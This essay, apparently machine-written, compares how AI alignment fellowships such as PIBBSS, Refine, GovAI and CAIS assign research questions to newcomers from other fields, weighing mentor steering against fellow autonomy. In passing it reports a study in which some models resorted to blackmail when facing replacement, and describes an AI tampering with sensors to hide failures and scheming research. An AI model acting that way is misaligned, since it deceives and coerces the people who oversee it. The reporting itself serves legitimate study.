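# Who Chooses the Question? Mentor Steering and Researcher Autonomy in Cross-Disciplinary AI Alignment Fellowships

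## How fellowships decide what a newcomer works on

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their designers and users intend. Since 2022, several organisations have run paid programmes in which researchers from other disciplines, such as biology, physics, philosophy and economics, work on alignment for a few months. The programmes differ a good deal in how much say these researchers, called fellows, have over the research question.

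Suppose an evolutionary biologist with a new doctorate on how traits spread through populations joins a three-month fellowship. Someone has to choose a research question soon, and an established alignment researcher could supply it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists a study of "subliminal learning" among its fellows' projects. In that study, a model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference, but only if both started from the same base model. A mentor could ask the biologist to find out which other traits pass between models in this way, a question that already has methods and an audience.

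A biologist could bring a question from their own field. Geneticists know that a harmful gene variant can become common simply because it sits beside a useful one on the chromosome, so a geneticist might ask whether training a network to be helpful also promotes traits that nobody selected for. Alignment researchers may never have framed the question that way, and they may have been right not to, since networks have no chromosomes. PIBBSS, a fellowship that pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society with alignment researchers, reported this difficulty after its first summer in 2022. Efforts to apply evolutionary theory to any particular phenomenon in deep learning seemed to stall because they needed a much more detailed account of how the two correspond.

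How hard it is for a biologist to move into alignment research depends on the area. Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents, goals and optimisation are. A biologist who has wondered what makes an organism goal-directed already thinks in similar terms. Prosaic alignment studies systems built with current machine-learning methods, and it requires more machine-learning knowledge than most biologists have. One Anthropic fellows' project of this kind put 16 leading models into simulated companies where they could send email and read sensitive information. Some of the models took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by tracing some of the steps that led to a particular output.

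### Why programmes look outside the field, and why mentors are few

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits from fields such as biology on the guess that their findings could ground thinking about advanced AI, which otherwise has little evidence to draw on. Several of these fields have studied intelligent and complex behaviour for decades. PIBBSS also hopes that people with different training will notice problems that AI alignment has neglected. The organisers say researchers must watch for differences between natural systems and AI designs, and each project needs a specific reason to expect its home discipline to help. They are sceptical of mixing disciplines for its own sake.

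The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation in San Francisco, recruited philosophers in 2023 for a narrower reason. It believed that much of the field's conceptual groundwork had yet to be done and that philosophers are practised at working with imprecise concepts. For a 2026 programme, it turned to economists, lawyers and international relations scholars, reasoning that they are trained to think rigorously about markets, institutions and how states behave.

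Fellows in these programs arrive knowing a great deal, but little of it is about alignment. Of the 20 fellows in the first PIBBSS cohort, six had next to no prior exposure to AI risk, ten knew of the subject but had not encountered its technical discussions, and four had encountered them. Someone has to tell the first sixteen which questions are already answered and which only seem important to outsiders. This is normally the job of an alignment mentor, an established alignment researcher who advises a fellow, usually in regular meetings.

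Mentors are in short supply. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a large training programme whose participants join a mentor's research stream, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. More money does not solve this, because each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. MATS Research has a stake in mentorship, and it presents the interviews as a synthesis of impressions, without counts. Still, the PIBBSS organisers had made the same complaint three years earlier. They considered running part of their programme with less mentoring and filling the gap with research facilitators, discussion among the fellows and pairings with junior AI researchers, but they thought this would be hard to do well.

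### Four decisions inside "steering"

In a mentor-steered design, the mentor supplies the research question or chooses among the fellow's proposals. In a fellow-led design, the fellow chooses the question, typically from their home discipline, with or without an adviser. These labels are useful shorthand, but they don't distinguish four roles that a programme can give to four different people: proposing the question, approving it, giving feedback during the work, and judging the result.

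Proposing a project and approving it are the steps most easily split between different people. The 2026 AI and Society Fellowship at CAIS promised its economists and lawyers "significant autonomy" and told them to define their own research directions. But it also required a short research proposal from every applicant and looked for people whose ideas would fit the fellowship's goals. Fellows were therefore free to propose their own questions, but CAIS screened them strictly at admission. Anthropic does nearly the reverse. Its mentors pitch projects drawn from the company's research priorities, so fellows have a real choice, but only among questions that someone at Anthropic already wants answered. Each fellow then shapes the chosen project with the mentor.

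Feedback is a separate way of steering a project, because criticism changes the work even when nobody can veto it. If a mentor asks a biologist each week how their work relates to language models, the biologist will probably end up with a project about language models. Some programmes try to reduce this influence by using a generalist mentor, who criticises a fellow's ideas but has no research agenda that the fellow is expected to join.

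Prospective employers may also influence what a fellow works on, even when the programme leaves the fellow entirely free to choose. A fellow who hopes for a post in an evolutionary biology department will write for that field's referees, whatever the mentor would prefer. PIBBSS's organisers suspected that academic incentives had drawn fellows in 2022 towards paper-like products and away from quick forum posts, and noted that such incentives can also influence the choice of topic.

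### Where real programmes sit

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who mentored in the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship, offered one of the most steered arrangements on record. Fellows had to choose a project from Kosoy's list, though they could work alone or in a group. The projects belonged to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents on the theory of how machines learn. A typical project was to explain an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or with more rigour, in a post for the Alignment Forum, the website where much of the field publishes. It might also involve proving some basic results that later work would need. Kosoy wanted people who had already proved original theorems, typically doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. The fellows were therefore newer to alignment than to the kind of thinking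 the agenda requires, which makes a set list easier to accept.

The standard PIBBSS route leaves more open. The organisation behind it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and keeps the old name for the fellowship. It scheduled two cohorts for 2026. The summer one ran in London from June to September and paid $4,000 a month plus help with housing. The current one, the first in the southern hemisphere, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. For that cohort PIBBSS planned on about 20 researchers and offered $3,000 a month for full-time work, along with accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. It addresses doctoral and postdoctoral researchers but accepts comparable experience without the credentials. The eligible fields include:

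- mathematics, physics and dynamical systems theory
- neuroscience, cognitive science and linguistics
- ecology and evolutionary biology
- philosophy, political and economic theory, media studies and the humanities at large

Applications to PIBBSS go through four stages. The first is written and consists of a CV, a personal statement of 600 to 800 words and, optionally, samples of work. The other three are interviews, in which the applicant and the programme discuss research interests, develop a project proposal and find a suitable mentor. Applicants don't need a project in mind when they start. Because the question has been through several conversations before the fellowship begins, it is hard to say afterwards who chose it. Competition for places also gives applicants a reason to propose something a mentor will want to discuss every week. In 2022 PIBBSS had 121 applications for what became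 20 places. Once the work begins, the mentor acts partly as a guide. The 2025 call from PIBBSS described the job as helping fellows find their way around AI risk and apply their own knowledge to it.

Kosoy's stream ran inside the London cohort, so one fellowship included both a fixed list and a negotiated project that summer. Any figure for "PIBBSS fellows" as a group may therefore average over quite different amounts of mentor steering.

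GovAI, which trains people for work on AI governance and policy, comes closer to the fellow-led end and is included here as a comparison from a field close to alignment. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend three months in London, from 18 January to 9 April, working on a topic of their choice for a salary of £12,000. Each fellow has a supervisor. Fellows explore the field for the first two weeks before settling on a proposal with their supervisor's input. Research managers help them decide what project and what kind of output would be most valuable. The exploration period seems sensible because newcomers have to choose a question when they know least about the field, though it takes up about a sixth of the fellowship. Fellows who are free to choose a topic do not always return to what they know. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* mentions some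 who extended earlier work and others who went into entirely new territory. GovAI's design relies on fellows' judgement about which research directions deserve priority, and this is one of the strengths it looks for in applicants.

Refine, an incubator that the London AI safety company Conjecture ran for five people from August to October 2022, went further still. It aimed to produce research directions that nobody in alignment was yet pursuing. Participants spent the first two weeks reading about and debating the history and philosophy of science, and were then to spend ten weeks working in short cycles. In each cycle, a participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and failings with the organiser, Adam Shimi. The two then decided whether to keep the idea open or close it, and even closed ideas had to be written up. Shimi, the generalist mentor, did not want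 participants to join an agenda of his own. He worried that a newcomer who learns the field from a specialist also adopts that specialist's view of what the problem is. Refine was still strict about judging the work, and five established researchers, including Kosoy, agreed in advance to look at the output of at least some participants and say whether it excited them. Four of the five participants had already worked in alignment or thought about it at length, so Refine was more a test of how to supervise people than of how to bring in outsiders.

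The CAIS philosophy fellowship of 2023 brought a group of philosophers together for about seven months to critique the existing conceptual literature on AI safety and build on it. Typical questions were whether advanced AI could pose an existential risk and what processes might shape such a system's behaviour. Guest speakers included well-known philosophers and a handful of machine-learning researchers. Fellows had some freedom in what they worked on, but in replies beneath *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety*, an organiser explained that the programme was full-time. Fellows could pursue an existing research agenda during working hours if it matched the sort of work CAIS was excited about, and otherwise in their free time. Halfway through, the fellows posted their drafts publicly, as CAIS put it, "to elicit feedback".

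The table sets these designs in rough order, from the most steered choice of question to the least.

| Programme | Who proposes the question | Who approves it | Who gives feedback | Who receives or judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's PIBBSS stream, 2026 | Kosoy, in a list | Kosoy, by drawing up the list | Kosoy | Readers of the Alignment Forum |
| Anthropic fellows | Mentors, by pitching | Fellow and mentor together | Mentor | Readers of a paper or other public output |
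| PIBBSS, standard route | Applicant and programme, in interviews | Programme and mentor, before the start | Mentor and cohort | Audience at a closing symposium |
| CAIS philosophy, 2023 | Fellows, within the programme's interests | CAIS | Other philosophers, guests, readers of drafts | Journals and AI safety researchers |
| CAIS AI and Society, 2026 | Fellow, in the application | CAIS, at admission | CAIS staff and partners | Academics at a closing workshop |
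| GovAI research track | Fellow | Fellow, with a supervisor's input | Supervisor, research managers, peers | The audience the fellow writes for |
| Refine, 2022 | Participant, again and again | Participant and generalist mentor | Generalist mentor | Five established alignment researchers |

Sorting the table by its last column would change the order of the fellowships. Refine, which restricted topics the least, had the most formal panel of judges, and GovAI fellows choose their audience as well as their subject.

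### Relevance, novelty and satisfaction

Which of these designs works best depends on whether they are judged by relevance, novelty or satisfaction. Relevance is how much answering the question would help with an alignment problem. Novelty is how far the question or method differs from what alignment researchers would have pursued anyway. Satisfaction is how content fellows and mentors say they are with the project and the programme.

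A project can score well on relevance and poorly on novelty, or the reverse. The follow-up on subliminal learning would score well on relevance, but if the mentor would have found someone else to do it by spring, the biologist has added only a few months' head start. This contribution is usually called counterfactual value, the value of a piece of work minus the value of what would have happened without it. A project that scores low on novelty can still have high counterfactual value, since an agenda with more open tasks than people may leave a plain, useful job undone for years. Kosoy holds that the learning-theoretic agenda is in this position. The question about traits that travel together in training would score well on novelty but might have no bearing on how anyone should train a model.

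Relevance and novelty are both hard to measure. A project's relevance may become clear only years later, so someone has to estimate it, and mentors are often best placed to do so. Their estimates also depend on their own agendas. A project from Kosoy's list, for example, is much more relevant if the learning-theoretic agenda is on the right track. Measuring novelty requires guessing what other people would have done.

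Programmes can measure satisfaction with a ten-minute form. In 2024 PIBBSS asked its mentors to rate the project's outcome out of ten, and to say whether they would mentor again and how useful mentoring was compared with their typical work. Programmes can collect such answers in the final week and publish them long before anyone knows how valuable the research was. But people can be satisfied for reasons unrelated to the research. The 2024 fellows praised their London office, and one found the free meals and snacks "incredibly convenient". Some people also don't respond. In 2022 PIBBSS received survey answers from 10 of its 14 mentors.

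The scores are even less reliable for comparing designs. A fellow who chose the question may like it for that reason, while a mentor who chose it may like the result because it advanced the mentor's agenda. Two equally high scores could therefore mean different things, and neither would show that the question was worth asking. No study has randomly assigned fellows to designs, so the scores also come from different kinds of people, those who wanted a list and those who wanted to choose freely. A low score can mislead as well. If the biologist spends three months establishing that travelling traits have no counterpart in the training of networks, the biologist may well give the project a low score in the last week, even though the answer would be useful to the next person with the same idea.

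## The arguments for steering and for autonomy

With no trial to cite, people who run or criticise alignment fellowships have based their arguments about who should choose the question mostly on their views of how science advances and what is wrong with alignment research. Adam Shimi and John Wentworth have made the fullest cases for keeping newcomers at some distance from the field's existing agendas. The arguments for steering are more scattered, and one of their best premises also comes from Shimi.

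### Inherited framings

Shimi explained the thinking behind Refine, his incubator with a generalist mentor, in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). The essay is about conceptual research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem is and what could solve it, as opposed to running experiments. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. None of the current approaches to alignment looks like a full solution.
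2. In difficult areas of science, important answers have often come from many partial attempts at a problem from different angles, which somebody may later combine.
3. Alignment therefore needs more people working on it from very different angles.
4. Almost every route into conceptual research relies on mentoring by current researchers, and newcomers absorb their mentors' "ontological commitments", that is, their assumptions about what the problem consists of.
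5. People who have absorbed those assumptions find it hard to explore a very different approach.
6. So programmes built on such mentoring will not produce the variety that alignment needs.

Shimi supports the claim about history with Hasok Chang's work on electrolysis and chemical atomism. By Shimi's reasoning, MATS, then called SERI MATS, was a kind of accelerated PhD that trained more researchers for existing agendas. He was less critical of PIBBSS, which he saw as aiming at diversity. But PIBBSS fellows also have established alignment researchers as mentors, so his worry should apply there too.

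This seems right as a description of apprenticeship, but Shimi doesn't show how hard the assumptions are to shed or name any researcher whom a mentor's framing held back. The worry is also weaker for a trained biologist than for an undergraduate, because the biologist has spent years absorbing a doctoral supervisor's view of what makes a good question. Three months of weekly meetings probably won't undo that. But a fellow who has never read about AI risk has nothing to compare the mentor's account with.

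A programme can address that last difficulty without giving up steering. Refine itself gave participants five posts to read beforehand, by Andrew Critch, Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who were all already well known in alignment. Shimi picked the posts because they take different views of the problem. A mentor with a fixed list of projects could assign the same reading.

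Shimi also gives the best reply to his own argument, which is that people who start alone have trouble getting feedback. Even established researchers get little on the Alignment Forum, so most feedback comes from asking colleagues, and newcomers usually have no colleagues to ask. Without feedback, he writes, it is hard to stay motivated or to keep the work relevant to the core problem. If he is right, a programme that removes the mentor to protect a fellow's originality may produce original work that nobody has checked.

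Shimi's answer was to use a generalist mentor, which also saves specialists' time. But that mentor must understand the problem deeply and see the value and the flaws in almost any approach, and in 2022 Refine had one such person, Shimi himself. After the first cohort, he wrote in *What I Learned Running Refine* that Conjecture planned no more cohorts for the foreseeable future, partly because fully pursuing the original aim would have taken more effort.

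### Easy problems and physicists

Wentworth, an alignment theorist who had agreed to help judge Refine's output, made a harsher case in December 2024. *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same, which he calls streetlighting.

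Wentworth illustrates this with two imaginary graduates who each spend a few months in a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with any likely bottleneck, but Bob's output is much easier to measure than his effect on human survival.

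The argument can be set out like this:

1. Researchers who produce visible results stay in the field, and researchers who don't tend to leave.
2. Easy problems give visible results sooner, whether or not they matter.
3. So the field fills up with people working on easy problems.
4. People with roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc can find a way into the hard problems.
5. If they join the existing field, its rewards will favour easy problems for them as well.
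6. So alignment should recruit such people and let them form a mostly separate community.

Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation for why newcomers turn to easier problems. In his example, a newcomer called Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, hiding the failures they need to learn from. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She then finds a justification, perhaps that the simpler version is a useful step. Wentworth says he has tried to train people out of this habit and has concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also says that physicists who grasp the hard parts tend to see where to start at once, citing the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

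Wentworth takes it as given that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers readers who doubt it to other essays. Thomas Kwa gave the essay minus four points in a review a year later, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct choice of tractable problems. LessWrong's *voting results for the 2024 review* listed Kwa's review among the more interesting ones. In an earlier comment, Kwa pointed out that Carol's excuses are also standard ways of solving problems. Mathematicians add a simplifying assumption to understand a question, and engineers solve an easier version before the hard one. Before anyone can work on a warning such as "nobody can tell what is going on inside these networks", someone has to turn it into well-defined pieces and then check that the pieces still matter.

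Kwa also thought that researchers stuck on a hopeless problem had done as much damage as researchers who drifted to easy ones. Kwa's example was decision theory, which by Kwa's rough and uncertain recollection once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time. If Kwa is right, a separate community of determined physicists could spend years on a hopeless question with nobody to tell them.

Leo Gao raised a different objection in the comments, that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao replied that the same was long true of research on making AI more capable, yet that field still advanced quickly. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how performance improves with scale.

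Wentworth seems to have been wrong about recruitment. He blamed university clubs connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) for filling the field with ordinary science undergraduates. According to a reply from the MATS side, undergraduates made up only about 20% of participants over its last four or so programmes. Kwa added that the typical participant was by then a physics PhD or a technical professional. If the field already has many physicists and most of its work is still streetlighting, Wentworth's remedy of adding more physicists may not help.

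It is also unclear whether skilled outsiders would want to do the work. One commenter had tried recruiting for ability alone, with a symposium on corrigibility (how to build an AI system that lets people correct it) aimed at mathematics olympiad medallists and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The people who stayed in the field were those who cared about the problem, had read about it and were willing to post their work online, rather than the top students. The commenter expected a room of skilled physicists to yield few motivated people and little good work. Another organiser replied that Wentworth had met willing physicists, and that their own groups had found no doctoral students because they hadn't looked for any. The commenter's experience was therefore with people younger than most fellows, while Wentworth's was with people who had already chosen to attend an alignment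 conference.

A physics doctoral student then asked in the same comments what to do. One person advised thinking about minds and AI from scratch, talking to other physicists, and studying the existing field as an anthropologist would study aliens. This adviser thought MATS would use up the student's energy and hope, and that $30,000 a year for independent thinking would be better. Another recommended MATS because the student would learn one subfield well and a dozen others slightly, and could drop the project afterwards if it was useless. The student, who had no research topic in mind, wanted some steering at first and was willing to start as an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions, expecting to have their own ideas later.

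Wentworth's argument supports fellow-led programmes less than it first appears to. He wants physicists to be free of the field's rewards, but he also wants them to work on what he regards as its core problems, and he doesn't suggest that they bring questions from physics. An evolutionary biologist who asks about harmful traits that spread alongside useful ones might still be choosing a question that is easy for a biologist over one that is central to alignment. A more favourable reviewer of the essay came closer to the fellow-led view, arguing that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the problem. But an outsider with excellent research taste in biology may not yet have any in alignment.

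### Why a mentor might choose better

The usual argument for steering is that a fellow has only about three months, and a project on an unimportant question uses up most of them. Newcomers can't reliably tell which questions are important, and established researchers are better at it, so an established researcher should choose.

Few people would dispute the claim about newcomers, but the claim about established researchers is harder to defend. Kwa observed that lists of alignment's "core hard problems" all differ, and that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher, wrote a 27-point list of disagreements with one of them. If the lists conflict, most of them must be wrong in places, and a fellow who takes a mentor's question is relying on that mentor's list.

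However, mentors who disagree about the best question can still agree that many others are bad. A mentor who can't tell which approach will succeed may well recognise a proposal refuted years ago, or one based on a mistaken assumption about how a network works. This is a good reason to let mentors reject a fellow's question, but a weaker reason to let them supply it.

The lack of feedback doesn't justify a set list of questions either. A fellow needs someone who understands the project well enough to criticise it, and a mentor can do that for a question the fellow brought. In practice, though, the quality of the criticism depends on the question, because specialists give the best criticism in their own subject. A learning theorist can find the gap in a proof about learning agents in an afternoon but may have nothing useful to say about linked genes. A programme that lets fellows choose freely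 therefore needs a wider range of advisers than one that works from a list.

Another argument for steering is that a discipline's questions survive because its methods can answer them and its members care about the answers, and neither makes the questions relevant to AI. The commenter who ran the symposium gave the example of Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist who spent time at OpenAI. In the commenter's opinion, Aaronson used techniques familiar from earlier research and produced nothing that really helped AI safety. This is one person's opinion of one researcher, as the commenter partly acknowledged.

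A defender of autonomy can answer that nobody knows in advance which question borrowed from another discipline will matter, and that alignment researchers are badly placed to guess because they don't know that discipline. This justifies trying such questions, but a fellowship has perhaps 20 places and needs some reason to prefer one question to another. PIBBSS makes a sensible compromise by requiring each project to have a specific reason to expect help from its home discipline. Under this rule, the biologist would have to say which features of a network correspond to neighbouring genes before spending three months on the analogy.

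### Yudkowsky's objection to both designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and whose writing helped start the field, rejects the assumption behind both designs that talented people from other fields can be recruited to do great alignment work. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that paying "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each would not produce such work.

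Yudkowsky gives three reasons. Such people made their names in fields where it is quickly clear whether a result is good, and they may do less well where it isn't. They also chose fields where others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. And they probably lack whatever ability lets a person notice alignment's difficulties unprompted, because it is rare. He says he can't explain or teach this ability.

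Yudkowsky says that accomplished outsiders probably don't know where the real difficulties are and can't tell good work from bad. This would support steering if mentors had better judgement, but he says the same of the funders, who in his view would need him standing over their shoulders. He also writes elsewhere in the list that the field of AI safety as a whole has no way to recognise real progress, and that most people in it choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. If so, most mentors would steer fellows badly, and fellows who chose for themselves would do no better.

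Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done their reading, especially those still in their twenties, have a better chance of contributing than a random person. This describes some fellows quite well, though not the ones who had barely heard of AI risk when they applied. He also imagines that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment and made real progress. So he doesn't think a background in another science is useless in itself.

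He himself suggests separating two payments that a fellowship combines. One person would credibly promise to pay large rewards for good work once it exists, and others could risk money beforehand on people they expected to win. He had only slightly more hope for this. It would leave the choice of question open, but somebody would still have to recognise good work before paying the rewards.

The argument depends entirely on Yudkowsky's judgement of the field, and he offers no comparison of outsiders with insiders. He also assumes that useful work requires researchers to see the central difficulties for themselves, but mentors like Kosoy think a mathematician can help by proving a result that someone else has identified as useful. On that view, a fellow doesn't need that rare ability if the mentor has it.

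### A small community

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises doubts similar to Yudkowsky's about the field's judgement, but on more sociological grounds. It describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers and funders often share offices, friends and partners. It warns that groupthink may pass for truth in such a setting, and that a few ideas may come to dominate the field's priorities. Funding is concentrated too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

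The main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail the computations inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed that surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods. Some of these researchers have since taken up mechanistic interpretability because students want supervision in it. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the attraction partly by students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

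A second example concerns "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A paper reported in Transformer compares research on scheming with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the apes' behaviour. The paper warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may over-interpret a model's behaviour in the same way.

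If a community has these faults, steering a newcomer towards its questions also passes on its mistakes. The article relies on interviews and published complaints and doesn't count how often anyone reinvented a method, so the size of the problem is unclear. It also includes arguments from the other side. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said that working with people you already know saves a good deal of checking. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an AI safety non-profit, noted that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, which is a long time at the frontier of AI.

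Insularity seems to me a better argument for recruiting outsiders than for letting them choose the question.

A linguist who joins a mentor's interpretability project might recognise in the first week that a supposedly new method was published years ago, whereas the same linguist working alone on a question from linguistics would never see the method. This helps only if the fellow feels free to tell the mentor. Wentworth's separate community of physicists would have a similar problem, since it would be smaller than the present field and have less contact with people who disagreed. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who took part in Refine and helped organise ILIAD, shares some of Wentworth's concerns, but argued that theory will be productive only if it engages with ordinary work on existing systems.

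### A worked example with invented numbers

Much of the disagreement is about whether to prefer frequent small results or rare large ones. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, makes the choice clearer.

Suppose a steered fellow has a 50% chance of producing a result worth 2 units. The question was already on the field's list, so there is a 60% chance that someone else would have produced the result anyway. The counterfactual value per fellow is 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4 units.

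A successful fellow-led project is worth 20 units, and there is a 10% chance that it would have happened anyway, so each success adds 20 × 0.9 = 18 units. Failures of either kind are worth nothing. The two designs break even when the fellow-led success rate times 18 equals 0.4, which gives a rate of 2.2%, or one fellow in 45.

At that rate, a cohort of 20 fellows has about a 64% chance (0.978^20) of producing no success. For a steered cohort of the same size, the chance is roughly one in a million. The two programmes are worth the same on average, but the steered one nearly always has a success to present at its closing symposium, while the other usually has none. A funder who judges by the symposium will keep funding the steered programme, much as funders in Wentworth's story keep paying Bob.

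The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. A higher break-even rate means fellow-led projects must succeed more often to be worth choosing.

| Assumption changed | Break-even success rate | Cohorts of 20 with no success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 64% |
| Steered projects succeed 80% of the time | 3.6% | 48% |
| Steered projects succeed 25% of the time | 1.1% | 80% |
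| A steered result is worth 5 | 5.6% | 32% |
| No steered result would have happened anyway | 5.6% | 32% |
| 90% of steered results would have happened anyway | 0.6% | 89% |
| A fellow-led result is worth 5 | 8.9% | 16% |
| A fellow-led result is worth 100 | 0.4% | 91% |
| Half of fellow-led results would have happened anyway | 4.0% | 44% |

The break-even rate depends most on the value assigned to a fellow-led success, which nobody has a good way to estimate. Raising that value from 5 to 100 cuts the rate from 8.9% to 0.4%. The rate also depends a good deal on the share of steered work that would have happened anyway. If Kosoy is right that the learning-theoretic agenda is short of people, that share is near zero there and the break-even rate is near 5.6%. For a popular topic with hundreds of applicants, the share may be closer to 90%.

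Wentworth would put the value of most steered results near zero, so almost any chance of a fellow-led success would be enough to justify autonomy. Yudkowsky would put both success rates near zero, so the choice of design would hardly matter. If newcomers can't recognise important questions, the break-even rate stays the same, but fellow-led projects are less likely to reach it.

The calculation leaves out mentors' time. If a steered fellow takes up hours in which the mentor would otherwise have produced 0.2 units, and a fellow-led project takes up none, the steered design's advantage halves and the break-even rate falls to 1.1%. The calculation also counts failed projects as worthless. Crediting each one with 0.5 units for ruling out an approach would bring the rate down to 0.9%, because the fellow-led design produces many more failures.

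Even with the right numbers, organisers would learn their programme's success rate slowly. Suppose one fellow-led programme has a success rate of 4.4%, twice the original break-even rate, and another has a rate of 1.1%, half of it. The better programme would have no success in 40% of its 20-person cohorts and the worse one in 80%, so a single cohort without a success is only twice as likely under the worse programme. At the break-even rate, a cohort of five, the size of Refine's, would have no success 89% of the time. Five cohorts of 20 without a success would be much stronger evidence, since the better programme would have such a run about 1% of the time and the worse one about 33%. By then the organisers would have paid for 100 fellows, and they would still need someone who could recognise a result worth 20.

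## What fellows and mentors reported when they were paired

The fullest record of such pairings comes from PIBBSS, whose organisers published a retrospective after each of its first three summers. They asked mentors whether the work had been worth their time, printed comments from fellows and, for 2022, reviewed the projects by research area. They were judging their own programme, and by the time the first retrospective came out they had applied for funding to run it again. No year had a comparison group, so the reports can't show how the same people would have done alone or under a stricter mentor. The reports are more trustworthy about where projects got stuck, because the organisers had little to gain from admitting problems.

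### What mentors thought their time was worth

PIBBSS chose its 20 fellows for 2022 by giving work tasks to about 60 of the 121 applicants and interviewing about 40. The fellows worked with 14 mentors for twelve weeks. The organisers thought that at least six to ten fellows (30% to 50%) had made interesting progress on promising research programmes. They were more positive about what fellows had learned, estimating that at least 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment and that the fellowship made a significant difference to 12. They believed that most of the programme's value lay in this better understanding, so they could count a fellow's summer as a success even if the project made no progress.

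Of the ten mentors who answered the survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it was strictly better. The other two presumably would have preferred the alternative. This comparison is more useful than asking whether mentors enjoyed themselves, because they have to consider what they gave up. Four mentors did not answer, so the share of all 14 who found the fellowship strictly better could be anywhere from 43% (6 of 14) to 71% (10 of 14).

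Mentors said they valued the fellowship because it helped them develop their thinking on their own research direction, sometimes through a fellow's unfamiliar perspective, and introduced them to possible collaborators. Some also valued the concrete research they had produced with their fellow. A mentor who gained a new way of thinking about an old problem might therefore be pleased with the summer even if the fellow's own question turned out to be poor.

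There are no such counts for 2023. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the second round with 18 fellows and 11 mentors, reported in *Retrospective* that fellows were satisfied overall, and that mentors found the programme a good use of their time and felt strongly that it should happen again. In support they printed four anonymous comments from fellows and seven from mentors. Organisers don't usually print complaints, so the praise itself is weak evidence, but some of the comments contain useful detail. One fellow wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during about six weeks in the programme's Prague office. Another seriously collaborated on research with five people they would not otherwise have worked with. A mentor said their university had plenty of smart people but almost none who worked on alignment, so they valued their two fellows mainly as people to try ideas on.

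PIBBSS reported numbers again in 2024. Six of eight mentors rated their project's outcome at seven out of ten or higher, and eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. Most also rated the mentoring as more useful than their typical work. PIBBSS did not say how many mentors it had that year, so the response rate is unknown. It also combined "pretty likely" and "somewhat likely" into one figure, which doesn't show how many mentors were hesitant.

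One mentor said a fellow had produced "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is easier to interpret than a rating of seven out of ten because it compares the work with other papers in mechanistic interpretability. The praise is quite modest, since it implies that about 30% of papers in the area are better, but this is a good result for someone who had been in the field for three months.

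PIBBSS seems to have published no comparable account of 2025 or of the London cohort of summer 2026. LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page lists retrospectives for the first three years only. Some individual results are public. LessWrong.ru, for example, carries a post on a theorem in algorithmic information theory from Mikhail Mironov's summer 2026 fellowship. But one theorem is little evidence of how a whole cohort fared. PIBBSS (2026) counted more than 73 alumni when it advertised the Cape Town programme. The three cohorts with retrospectives account for about 50 of them, so outsiders don't know what the mentors of the other 20 or more thought.

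The one outside count of what alumni do next, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers 647 alumni of similar fellowships, 31 of them from PIBBSS. Three of those 31 (9.7%) later did another fellowship, about the same rate as in the whole group (11.1%). This is weak evidence about whether PIBBSS alumni stay in the field, because the figure doesn't distinguish those who went straight into alignment jobs from those who returned to neuroscience.

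### Where the disciplines already shared a vocabulary

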